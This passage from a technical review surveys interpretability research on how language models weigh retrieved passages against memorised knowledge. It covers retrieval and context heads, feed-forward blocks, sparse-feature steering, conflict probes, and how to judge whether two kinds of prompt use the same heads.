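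These heads also worked in prompts longer than the ones they were found in. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads found in 32,000-token prompts achieved 85.2% recall at 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6% for heads found at the full length. The gap was wider on a separate task that used shuffled documents, at 63.9 against 67.2. But 32,000 tokens is already a long prompt, so these results don't show whether heads found in one sentence would transfer to long prompts.

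Models that locate evidence almost equally well can differ widely in how well they use it. On claims about whole books, query-focused heads in Llama 3.2 3B placed the relevant chapters among the top five 94.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for those in Llama 3.1 70B. But when each model then judged the claims from its selected chapters, the 3B model was right 24.4% of the time and the 70B model 74.1%.

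The questions did not test conflicts between passages and the model's memory. Chat histories contain private details that a model could not know, and the other documents were not altered to state falsehoods. Even in a conflict, the score would be ambiguous, because the travel site and the news report are both relevant to the question about the president's residence, and a head that attends to both would score highly whichever answer the model gave.

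In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) adapted two models to contexts of 32,000 tokens by training them on real questions or on artificial ones of varying realism. Training on artificial text produced largely the same retrieval heads as training on real text, but often led to worse performance. On questions with one relevant paragraph among many, Llama 3 8B reached an F1 score of 0.83 after training on real data and at most 0.49 after training on artificial data.

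Copying the activations of the shared heads from a better model into a worse one improved the worse one. Having the right heads was therefore necessary but not sufficient, because training on real data had made the same heads more effective. Similarly, a comparison of short and long prompts may find the same heads in both settings even though they work much better in one. Here too, none of the artificial text was designed to contradict memory, and some of it replaced names with meaningless four-character codes.

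### The active heads change from token to token

A fixed list of retrieval heads comes from averaging over many words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) recorded which heads copied at each step as five models repeated a random string of letters and digits from a long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

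The team compared the active sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity between neighbouring tokens was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest of the five models, and 0.51 in the highest. In some models, therefore, most of the active heads changed from one token to the next.

In an answer such as "the Luxembourg Palace", different heads may supply "Luxembourg" and "Palace", and if "Luxembourg" spans several tokens, different heads may supply its parts. Many conflict studies search for heads using only the first token of an answer, so they could miss some of them. Random strings may exaggerate how much the heads change from one token to the next, since the pieces of a random string aren't connected by meaning.

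Lin and colleagues also argue that even a long fixed list would miss most of the active heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the active set and the 20 best heads overall was 0.35, and it fell to 0.1236 when they extended the list to 100. But the two sets differ greatly in size, which limits how similar they can be. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on the list of 100, the similarity is only 13/100, or 0.13. The observed value is close to that maximum, so nearly all the active heads must have been among the top 100. The set of active heads seems to change, but mostly within a stable group that makes up about a tenth of the model's heads.

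Pruning gave clearer evidence that timing matters. The team ran each step once to see which heads were copying, pruned those heads, and ran the step again. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of pruned heads rose to 20. Other heads, including several from the fixed list, began to copy when the usual ones were missing, but they did not make up for the loss. Pruning an equal number of heads from the fixed list did less harm, which is partly expected because the step-by-step method selects heads that are copying at that moment.

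The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. For this test, the team measured attention to the supporting facts instead of exact copying. They then used five heads to select which parts of the text the model could see. Choosing the five heads again at each retrieval step, rather than keeping them fixed, raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.51 to 0.56 but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.54 to 0.50. The random strings could not conflict with the models' memory, and the Wikipedia passages were not written to conflict with it.

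### Strengthening the heads

If models fail on long contexts because they lose track of evidence, strengthening the query-focused heads that find it should help. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested how these heads behave as a text grows by asking Qwen3 8B to trace a path through a network given as a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%, but the heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5% at most steps.

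What shrank was the amount of attention it received. A head's attention weights sum to one, so each additional word competes for a share. The heads were still pointing to the right place, but too weakly for the rest of the model to use the information. DySCO, the team's method, tries to correct this each time the model produces a token:

1. Run the model up to its middle layers and average the attention of the query-focused heads.
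2. Select the words that receive most of this attention.
3. Run the whole model, adding $\log \beta$ to the attention score of each selected word in every head, where $\beta > 1$.

The last step multiplies a selected word's weight by $\beta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3 8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and by 3.5 points on a test of retrieving one conversation from many similar ones. On LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens, the unmodified model scored 43.4. The method scored 47.0 with random heads and 51.2 with query-focused heads, so the choice of heads accounted for part of the gain.

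The method requires no training, but the extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, so the model writes more slowly. Total computation rises by only around 4% to 6%, because reading a long prompt takes far more computation than writing a short answer.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, changed the model's weights instead. Their method, RetMask, generates two replies to each request, one from the normal model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads pruned, then trains the model to prefer the normal reply. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Its score for citing sources rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Training did not noticeably hurt performance on general tasks, but it used 294,000 examples.

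The training examples were short, with requests averaging 64 tokens, and the team had identified the heads in texts of at most 5,000 tokens. The improvement at 128,000 tokens is therefore evidence that identifying heads and training on short texts can improve results on long ones, at least when the problem is locating the relevant information.

The evidence that retrieval heads were responsible is weaker. Pruning random heads to produce the worse reply raised Llama's overall score to 47.04. In Qwen3 8B, random pruning scored slightly higher than RetMask at the longest context length (45.86 against 45.62, both up from 44.73). On HELMET's question-answering tasks with retrieved passages, which are closest to RAG, RetMask added 1.1 points to Llama's score, while training against replies from a smaller model added twice as much.

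### Focus directions

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, used 20 retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. They looked for the heads in Llama 3.2 3B that attended most to this document while the model was answering, and called them contextual heads. The name is similar to that of the context heads found on short prompts, but contextual heads were selected without any knowledge conflict.

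The team first adjusted these heads using labels that showed which document was relevant. Unmodified, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. When the team strongly increased attention to the relevant document in the top 20 of the model's 672 heads, accuracy rose to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model achieved when given only that document. Removing nearly all of those heads' attention to it lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document.

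A working system has no such labels, so the team trained two vectors for each head that would shift its attention towards relevant text in general. They add these focus directions, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, to the head's queries and keys:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Q + \alpha d_Q)(K + \alpha d_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{F}}\right)$$

$F$ is the length of each vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. With 20 heads and $\alpha = 0.3$, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. Most of the additional attention came from the attention sink, and attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 45.8% because the heads also attended more to irrelevant documents.

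The benefits were uneven on other tasks. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a mild version ($\alpha = 0.2$, 20 heads) lowered Llama's score on HELMET's retrieved-passage questions from 63.0 to 60.3 but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 57.7 to 58.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that focus directions could switch a model between its context and its memory, but they did not test this.

Such a switch would be limited because focus directions and DySCO increase attention to whatever looks relevant to the question, and the travel site's false sentence about the president looks just as relevant as the news report's true one.

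### When the passage contradicts memory

Two studies applied the idea to NQ-Swap, where each passage states a false answer. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, found copying heads with the needle test and pruned them in a second copy of the model. They then combined the predictions of the two copies:

$$p(x_t) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}}(x_t) - \alpha \log p_{\text{pruned}}(x_t)\big]$$

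This favours words to which the normal model assigns a higher probability than the pruned model does, which should be words that depend on the retrieval heads. The method increases $\alpha$ when the model's predictions are less certain.

| Correct answers on NQ-Swap (%) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.6 | 76.1 |
| DeCoRe | 66.1 | 79.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 74.2 | 84.7 |

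Heads identified using long texts without any conflict therefore helped models follow short passages that contradicted their memory. They also helped the smaller model on MemoTrap, a set of instructions that go against familiar phrases, where its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.1%. Context-aware decoding did better on NQ-Swap, plausibly because its comparison run omits the passage entirely, while pruning retrieval heads removes only part of the passage's influence.

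Kahardipraja and colleagues went further by pruning heads on both sides of the conflict. After separating in-context heads from parametric heads by their credit for the answer, as described earlier, they split each head's credit according to where its attention fell. They identified task heads by credit from the words of the question and retrieval heads by credit from the answer in the passage. The task heads were most active in the middle layers and the retrieval heads in later ones.

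To test the retrieval heads, the researchers hid a poem's title in a short biography, asked no question, and forced the heads to attend to the title. Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced the title with a recall of 93%, compared with 16% when they forced random heads to attend to it. The retrieval heads evidently copy whatever they attend to, even if it makes no sense as an answer.

On NQ-Swap, pruning the in-context heads restored many of the remembered answers that the false passages had displaced. The table shows recall of the true answer as a percentage, and its last column shows how well each model does with no passage.

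| Model | No heads pruned | 20 pruned | 60 pruned | 100 pruned | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 16.9 | 51.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.3 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 9.2 | 44.6 |

Pruning Mistral's 100 in-context heads made it give the true answer almost as often as it would have without the false passage. In Llama and Gemma, pruning too many heads undid the gain, perhaps because it removed the task heads, which the models needed to interpret the question properly.

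Pruning parametric heads had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. It raised recall of the passage's false answer by at most seven or eight points in each model (in Llama, for example, from 68.7% to 76.4%). Recall had less room to rise, since it was only about 87% even with true passages.

These results could mean that in-context heads promote the passage's answer over the one from memory, or simply that a model without them can't extract information from the passage. Another of the team's results favours the second explanation, because pruning the same heads also lowered recall when the passage gave the true answer and there was no conflict to resolve. If the heads only resolved conflicts, pruning them should have had little effect there. The in-context heads were also more important to the answers than heads chosen by copying. Pruning 20 of them lowered Llama's recall about as much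 as pruning 100 copying heads.

The individual examples are less clear-cut than the averages, and a model that loses access to the passage doesn't always recall the correct answer. One passage credited the expansion of Versailles to the singer Carrie Underwood instead of Louis XIV. The normal model answered "Louis XIII", a name that also appears in the passage, and the pruned model correctly answered "Louis XIV". Another passage named Jacques Cousteau as the writer of "Knockin' on Heaven's Door". The normal model repeated this, but the pruned model gave a vague reply that named nobody.

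### Telling where an answer came from

If retrieval heads write an answer only when the model copies it, their activity should reveal the answer's source. Kahardipraja and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a weighted sum that they fitted to the outputs of the retrieval heads (40 of them in Llama). For a possible answer token $t$, the probe computes

$$s(t) = \sum_{h} w_h\, \ell_h(t)$$

where $\ell_h(t)$ is the logit-lens score of $t$ in head $h$'s output, which indicates how strongly the head promotes that token, and $w_h$ is the fitted weight. A high total means that the answer came from the passage, and a low one that it came from memory.

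The team measured the probe's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random passage answer higher than a random memorised one. It was 95% for Llama, 98% for Mistral and 94% for Gemma. The researchers also weighted the heads' attention in a similar way to identify the word in the passage that the model had copied, and were right 97% of the time for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma. Tracing credit backwards through the whole network was more accurate (98%, 99% and 96%), but it requires an additional pass through the model.

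These figures come from favourable conditions. The team kept only questions for which the true and the false answer were both among the model's ten most likely tokens, and each prompt held a single passage. NQ-Swap also replaces the true answer in the passage, so a strong signal from the copying heads almost always indicates the false answer. With the five passages about France, the model could copy "Élysée" from the news report, and the probe would presumably attribute the answer to the context. That attribution would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model also remembered the fact.

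### How far the sets of heads overlap

The studies above define their heads differently, so two lists of "retrieval heads" may share few heads. The table gives the overlaps the researchers counted and the number of shared heads expected by chance.

| Lists compared | Model | Shared heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and query-focused heads, top 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1 |
| Copying and query-focused heads, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 |
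| Query-focused heads from separate samples of questions, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 51 to 53 | 4 |
| Copying and contextual heads, top 20 | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 0.6 |

All the overlaps are well above chance, but Zhang and colleagues got much more consistent lists of heads when they repeated one method on new questions than when they switched methods on the same model. The choice of method therefore accounts for much of the disagreement. If researchers used different methods for short and long prompts, a low overlap between the two lists would be weak evidence that prompt length changes which heads matter.

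Kahardipraja and colleagues come closest to comparing retrieval heads with context heads. In all three of their models, the 40 strongest retrieval heads mostly ranked high among the in-context heads, although they plotted this without giving a count. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because they identified both groups with the same kind of attribution score on the same NQ-Swap passages. In Gemma, a few of the task heads ranked as parametric.

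None of these studies compares its retrieval heads with the context heads that Jin and colleagues, or Li and colleagues, located on one-sentence prompts. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient first model for this comparison, because most of the lists needed to count the shared heads should already exist. Zhang's team and Kahardipraja's team both listed retrieval heads for it, and Lou and colleagues have already run PH3 and JuICE on it.

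## The view that the choice is made largely outside single heads

A model can find the right passage and still write something that the passage contradicts. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined replies in which Llama 2 7B had strayed from an accurate retrieved text. They split the retrieved text into chunks and noted which chunk received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty words. GPT-4o judged that this chunk was enough to expose the error in 77.5% of cases.

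If the heads had already found the evidence, something else may have determined the answer. It may have been the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research identified as the main store of facts. It may also have been a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed vector along which the stream's value differs depending on whether the model follows the context or its memory. Under both explanations, heads still matter because "Rome" can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, but no particular head determines whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris".

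### Feed-forward blocks in faulty replies

Sun and colleagues used RAGTruth, a set of model replies in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support. The tasks are question answering, news summaries and writing from structured data, so the replies are whole texts rather than single names. This makes the dataset closer to real RAG than most conflict experiments are. But the labels don't show that the faulty words came from the model's memory, so a hallucination may not involve a knowledge conflict.

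The team gave every head a context score. They took the 10% of context tokens to which the head attended most, averaged those tokens' final-layer vectors, and measured how similar the average was to the final-layer vector of the word being written. Each feed-forward block got a "parametric knowledge" score, which compares the logit-lens readout just before the block with the readout just after it:

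$$P^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{before}}),\; q(x^{\text{after}})\big)$$

Here $q$ is that readout. JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In hallucinated replies, the late feed-forward blocks had higher scores, and 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads had lower context scores.

Both scores measure something less specific than their names suggest. The feed-forward score measures how much a block changes the prediction, not what it changes the prediction to, so a block that strengthened "Luxembourg" after the model had read the travel site would also count as adding parametric knowledge. The head score depends on final-layer vectors, which every other part of the network helps to shape. A head that attends to the right words can therefore score poorly because a later block overrode it. Almost every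 head differed between good and bad replies, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the reply as a whole.

In separate interventions, Sun and colleagues also randomised the attention of the 32 strongest copying heads and multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Each change affected the likelihood of truthful replies more than the same change to neighbouring components did. So both kinds of component matter, although a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation.

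The two scores together predict hallucinations better than either does alone. The table shows each version's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) on RAGTruth when the team scored replies token by token.

| Model | Feed-forward score only | Head score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

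On RAGTruth, most of the predictive power came from the heads. On Dolly, the feed-forward score was slightly better than the head score in two of the three models. The method also worked on Dolly, but the team chose the components again for that dataset. For Llama 3 8B, it used one head and one feed-forward block on Dolly, compared with three heads and 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks on RAGTruth, which hardly narrows down where in the model the effect occurs.

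Sun and colleagues suggest that models may lose evidence their heads have found because copy-suppressing heads remove it, but they did not test this. If they are right, the 77.5% figure does not count against an explanation based on heads, because a different set of heads would be causing the loss.

### Silencing feed-forward blocks

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case in *ParamMute* by switching off feed-forward blocks. They first measured the fraction of neurons active in each block in Llama 3 8B. In layers roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the network, this fraction was higher for answers they labelled unfaithful. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern.

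To find the model's answer from memory, the team asked each question five times without a passage and kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed. They called the majority answer unfaithful if it contradicted the passage. They were therefore comparing questions the model gets wrong from memory with questions it gets right, so the extra activity might reflect unreliable knowledge rather than the model ignoring its documents.

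The team then set the eight most suspect blocks to zero. They also trained the model further, rewarding correct answers and penalising answers that it could have given just as confidently without the passage. The test questions came from six question-answering collections, and each was paired with one genuine passage that corrects something the model had learned wrongly. This reverses the usual set-up, in which a false sentence contradicts something the model had learned correctly.

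| Llama 3 8B | Answers matching the passage (%) | Answers matching memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Eight feed-forward blocks off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, same feed-forward blocks off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, attention off in the same layers | 68.4 | 6.8 |
| Training, feed-forward blocks off in random layers | 67.7 | 7.2 |

The second row is the best evidence for the feed-forward view. Silencing the feed-forward blocks, without any training, made the model follow the passage more often and cut memorised answers by about 40%. The fifth row is harder to reconcile with this view, because switching off attention in the same layers worked almost as well, even though Huang and colleagues had chosen those layers based on their feed-forward activity.

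The silenced blocks also do much more than recall facts. With them silenced, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 9.9%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It returned to 63.7% when the team switched the blocks back on. Silencing them may weaken memorised answers partly because it impairs the model more broadly. An appendix contains two incompatible accounts of how turning down the blocks affects answers that agree with the passage. In one, these answers become more likely, and in the other, slightly less likely.

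The choice of layers did carry over to other data. Huang and colleagues used the same eight layers throughout, including in a test where they shuffled two more retrieved passages in with the correct one. In that test, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on all six collections. But training had also used three-passage prompts, so this doesn't show that an effect found with one passage persists when others are added.

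Some of the same researchers have since criticised the idea of a fixed list. In *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they argue that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't tell you how much that component should contribute, and that the right amount changes from word to word. Their method leaves the model frozen and gives every feed-forward block a gate, which multiplies the block's output by

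$$\alpha_t^{\ell} = \lambda\, \sigma\big(w_\ell^{\top} h_t^{\ell} + b_\ell\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the constant $\lambda$ lets the gate either amplify or weaken a block. All gates start at 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ according to whether the finished answer is faithful to the passage. The method outperformed competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard RAG tasks.

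A gate that works shows that feed-forward blocks are a good place to intervene. It is weaker evidence of where the choice arises, because the gate's input is the residual stream $h_t^{\ell}$, which already contains the output of earlier heads. The information that closes the gate could have come from those heads.

### Steering with sparse features

Several teams have tried to edit the residual stream directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (131,072 features in this case). Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, unlike individual entries of the hidden state, which mix many.

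Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, built a method called SpARE on this idea:

1. Run the model on conflicting passages and separate the cases in which it followed the passage from those in which it followed memory.
2. Find the features whose activity best predicts which of the two happened.
3. On a new prompt, subtract the features that go with the unwanted behaviour from the hidden state at the last position and add those that go with the wanted one.

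The team tested it on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, with short answers and three worked examples in every prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended source.

| Model and data | Memory, before | Memory, steered | Passage, before | Passage, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | 26.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQ-Swap | 26.3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 73.8 |
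| Llama 3 8B, MacNoise | 19.0 | 30.7 | 69.4 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MacNoise | 17.1 | 35.5 | 59.3 | 88.0 |

For Gemma, this took fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers. But subtracting the unwanted features without adding the wanted ones reduced accuracy to zero for both sources, and adding the wanted ones alone did worse than no steering. SpARE works on both datasets, but the team tuned it on held-out examples from each and says it is unclear whether it would work for questions with several reasoning steps or for long answers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) continues this line of work.

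Steering worked best in the middle layers. After an edit at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, the shape of the residual stream changed noticeably only from about layer 19. If the team had steered towards the passage, a few entries became much larger than the rest at that point. The same thing happens when the model follows a passage without steering. Later parts of the network seem to act on whatever the edited features represent.

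### One direction for context or memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, narrowed the search to a single direction. They gave the model a false context, a question and an instruction to ignore the context or rely only on it. Only the instruction changed between paired runs, so any internal difference had to come from it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on paragraphs from Fakepedia, a collection of machine-written texts that support false facts, until it could follow both instructions.

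They then copied attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to turn a context answer into a memory answer, or the reverse. But neither answer could be transferred without layer 24, and when the model was going to give the context answer, that answer stayed improbable in the intermediate readouts until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

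At layer 16, the team trained a unit vector $u$ so that swapping only the component along $u$ would swap the answers:

$$\tilde h = (I - uu^{\top})\, h_{\text{context}} + uu^{\top} h_{\text{memory}}$$

The edited state keeps everything from the context run except its value along $u$, which comes from the memory run. Next, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, to 6 for context and −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model gave both answers correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same vector also worked on the ordinary instruction-tuned model (73%), which had not been trained on the task, and on the base model when the prompt contained examples.

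The direction also worked on questions that need an extra reasoning step and on arithmetic with redefined numbers, though models did better when they could copy the answer from the context. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had a similar direction. This result has held up across more settings than any other in this line of work, but all the contexts were short and none contained competing documents. Lou and colleagues have since reported a steering direction that generalises across knowledge conflicts.

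Steering vectors from question answering do not necessarily transfer to other tasks. *That's Deprecated! (2025)* studies conflicts in code generation, such as a prompt that contradicts what the model remembers about a programming library. In an eight-billion-parameter model, these vectors changed whether the model relied on the prompt or its memory when writing code in only about 13% of cases.

Minder and colleagues found a direction that encodes whether the user asked the model to follow the context or its own knowledge. A RAG prompt usually contains no such request, so the model may choose between the two by other means, even if setting the direction by hand would override that choice.

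### Reading a conflict before the answer appears

Detecting a conflict between the passage and the model's memory is easier than finding where the model chooses between them. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect such conflicts, and these worked best on hidden states from the middle layers.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions (2025)* reports that the hidden states for agreeing and contradicting statements are linearly separable (a flat boundary can divide them) and that irrelevant text blurs the division. The evidence for the blurring is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot can't establish that a flat boundary exists or show how far irrelevant text moves it. A table of divergences between the two groups is more useful. In Qwen models the divergence was generally larger in deep layers, although in the 8B model it fell from 0.545 at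 layer 4 to 0.232 at layer 8 before reaching 0.655 at layer 32.

A classifier of this kind may be detecting that a sentence looks false rather than that it contradicts the model's memory. Its training pairs consist of real facts and edited, false versions of them. If the model knows the facts, the sentences that contradict its memory are the same ones that look false.

The resulting system, ProbeRAG, uses GPT-4o to break long, noisy passages into single statements instead of reading them whole. A filter drops statements that have little to do with the question, and the classifier checks the rest one at a time. Further training then rewards the model for attending to the statements the classifier flagged, so the system still relies partly on attention heads.

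Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, look for conflict at each word of the answer. They run the model with and without the document and combine three signals:

- how far the two sets of output probabilities differ;
- how far the hidden states differ, averaged over all layers;
- how much the prediction changes between the middle layer and the last one when the document is present.

The method applies context-aware decoding more strongly to words with a higher combined score. On edited passages from NQ-Swap, PopQA and TriviaQA, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, its answers matched the document more often than those of any competing method. Words that carried the answer received 3.3 times the weight of others, so a conflict is concentrated in a few words. This fits the earlier finding that different retrieval heads are active at different tokens.

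FIDES provides little evidence about mechanism, however. Its hidden-state signal mixes heads and feed-forward blocks from every layer, and it has little effect in the printed formula. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so after the paper's scaling the signal can't exceed 0.2. With its weight of 0.3 and the final multiplier of 1.5, it adds at most 0.09 to the strength of the correction, which is below the minimum of 0.1 that every word receives anyway. Unless the team's code differs from the formula, the strength of the correction depends almost entirely on the other two signals.

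### Do heads write to the direction?

A direction that can be read or steered may not be where the model makes the decision. It may only reflect a decision made elsewhere, and steering it may change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. For instructed choices, Minder and colleagues addressed both problems by swapping values that the model had produced itself, and showed that attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 could flip the answer.

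That is good evidence that heads write the signal and the direction carries it. But the team replaced the outputs of all 160 heads in the five layers together, so the result doesn't show whether a handful of heads set the direction or all of them contribute a little. Feed-forward blocks in those layers also responded to the transplanted outputs, so they may have written part of the signal.

The additivity of the residual stream makes it possible to find out. At the last position, the value along $u$ after layer 16 is exactly

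$$s = u^{\top}x^{0} + \sum_{\ell \le 16}\Big(\sum_{k} u^{\top} h_{\ell,k} + u^{\top} m_{\ell}\Big)$$

where $x^0$ is the token's initial vector, $h_{\ell,k}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is that layer's feed-forward output. Every component's direct share of $s$ is one dot product. A suitable experiment would take pairs of prompts that differ slightly but lead to "Rome" in one case and "Paris" in the other, with no instruction about which source to use. It would pick the heads whose shares differ most and transplant their outputs from the "Paris" run into the "Rome" run. A second version would do the same while holding $s$ at its original value, and a third would change only $s$.

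| If this is true | Heads transplanted | Heads transplanted, $s$ held fixed | Only $s$ changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads write, the direction carries | Answer flips | Answer stays | Answer flips |
| Heads act by another route | Answer flips | Answer flips | Answer stays |
| Heads do not matter to the choice | Answer stays | Answer stays | Either |

The transplant experiment needs three controls. Freezing the feed-forward outputs would separate the heads' direct contribution from later blocks' response to it. Transplanting random groups of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen heads. The chosen heads should also be transplanted together, because backup heads can hide the effect of transplanting one. If only very large groups flip the answer, the choice does depend on attention, but memory heads and context heads are the wrong units for describing it.

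The experiment should also cover heads after layer 16, which may read the direction rather than write to it. Such a head would retrieve "Rome" or "Paris" according to a choice already made. This could explain why some of Gemma's heads switched which answer they supported between a sentence and a paragraph, and why JuICE gains from selecting heads that act consistently in both. Pruning a head that reads the direction would still change the answer, so an ordinary pruning test can't distinguish it from a head that determines the choice.

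No published study appears to have run this experiment on retrieved text. It would suit long prompts because $s$ is a single number at the last position, however many passages come before it, though an answer of several words would need a measurement at each word. With the five passages about the French president, an experimenter could add irrelevant passages one at a time and measure the gap in $s$ between "Luxembourg" runs and "Élysée" runs. If the gap narrows because the heads found on short prompts contribute less, diluted attention is the likely cause. If those heads' shares hold steady while the feed-forward shares change, the heads are still working and the narrowing comes from outside them.

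## What would show that two prompts use the same heads

The views described so far disagree partly because they rely on different meanings of "the same heads". Jin and colleagues relied on pruning: heads located on sentences about capitals also changed the answers to search queries. Research on retrieval heads relies mainly on rankings. The copying view is about what a head does. For two kinds of prompt, such as the one-sentence France prompt and the five passages about the president's residence, these are three separate claims:

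- Same ranking: the heads that score highest on one kind of prompt also score highest on the other.
- Same effect: pruning a given set of heads changes the answers in the same direction, and by a similar amount, on both.
- Same computation: the heads attend to the same kind of word on both and write the same kind of information.

### How each claim can hold without the others

A head can rank highly on both prompts but have opposite effects on them if the score ignores direction, as Jin and colleagues' gradient score does. For example, a head might copy "Rome" on the short prompt and suppress "Luxembourg" on the long one. Pruning it would make the model follow the false statement less on the short prompt and more on the long one. Two of Gemma's heads reversed their effect when a paragraph replaced a sentence.

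Pruning the same heads can have the same effect on two prompts for different reasons. Suppose that removing 51 heads makes the model follow the false statement 20 percentage points more often on both short and long prompts. Those heads might suppress "Rome" on the short prompt but copy "Élysée" from the news report on the long one. The ranking of heads may also differ, because on the long prompt the model might depend even more on other heads that find the right passage.

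A head can also do the same computation on both prompts but have a large effect on only one. For example, a head might copy whatever word it attends to by adding twice its attention weight to that word's logit. If its weight on "Rome" is 0.6 in the first prompt, it adds 1.2. If irrelevant text in the second prompt cuts its weight on "Luxembourg" to 0.05, it adds only 0.1. On the second prompt, the head drops out of the ranking and pruning it changes almost nothing.

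Even if a head plays the same role in two prompts, it may not perform the same computation in both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which a head that copies names kept that role across differently worded prompts but carried different internal signals.

### How much overlap is informative

Rankings are the easiest of the three to compare, but the numbers need a baseline. Take a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and two lists that each contain the top 5%, or 51 heads. If the lists were unrelated, each head on the first would have a 51 in 1,024 chance of appearing on the second, so the expected number of shared heads is

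$$\frac{51 \times 51}{1024} \approx 2.54$$

The Jaccard similarity would then be about

$$J = \frac{2.54}{51 + 51 - 2.54} \approx 0.026$$

Unrelated lists would share seven or more heads about 1% of the time, and ten or more about once in 10,000 times. Ten shared heads would be strong evidence that the lists are related. But the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.11, and 41 of the 51 heads on each list would be missing from the other, so more overlap than expected by chance isn't enough to show that two prompts use the same heads.

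A more useful comparison is with a second search on fresh prompts of the same kind. Suppose two searches on one-sentence prompts share 40 heads, while a one-sentence list and a five-passage list share 15. Relative to chance, the second pair has a third of the overlap that one could expect if nothing had changed:

$$\frac{15 - 2.5}{40 - 2.5} \approx 0.33$$

If the two searches on one-sentence prompts had shared only 18 heads, the same calculation would give 0.81. Fifteen shared heads would then be weak evidence that short and long prompts use different heads, because repeating the search on one-sentence prompts would also change which heads it found.

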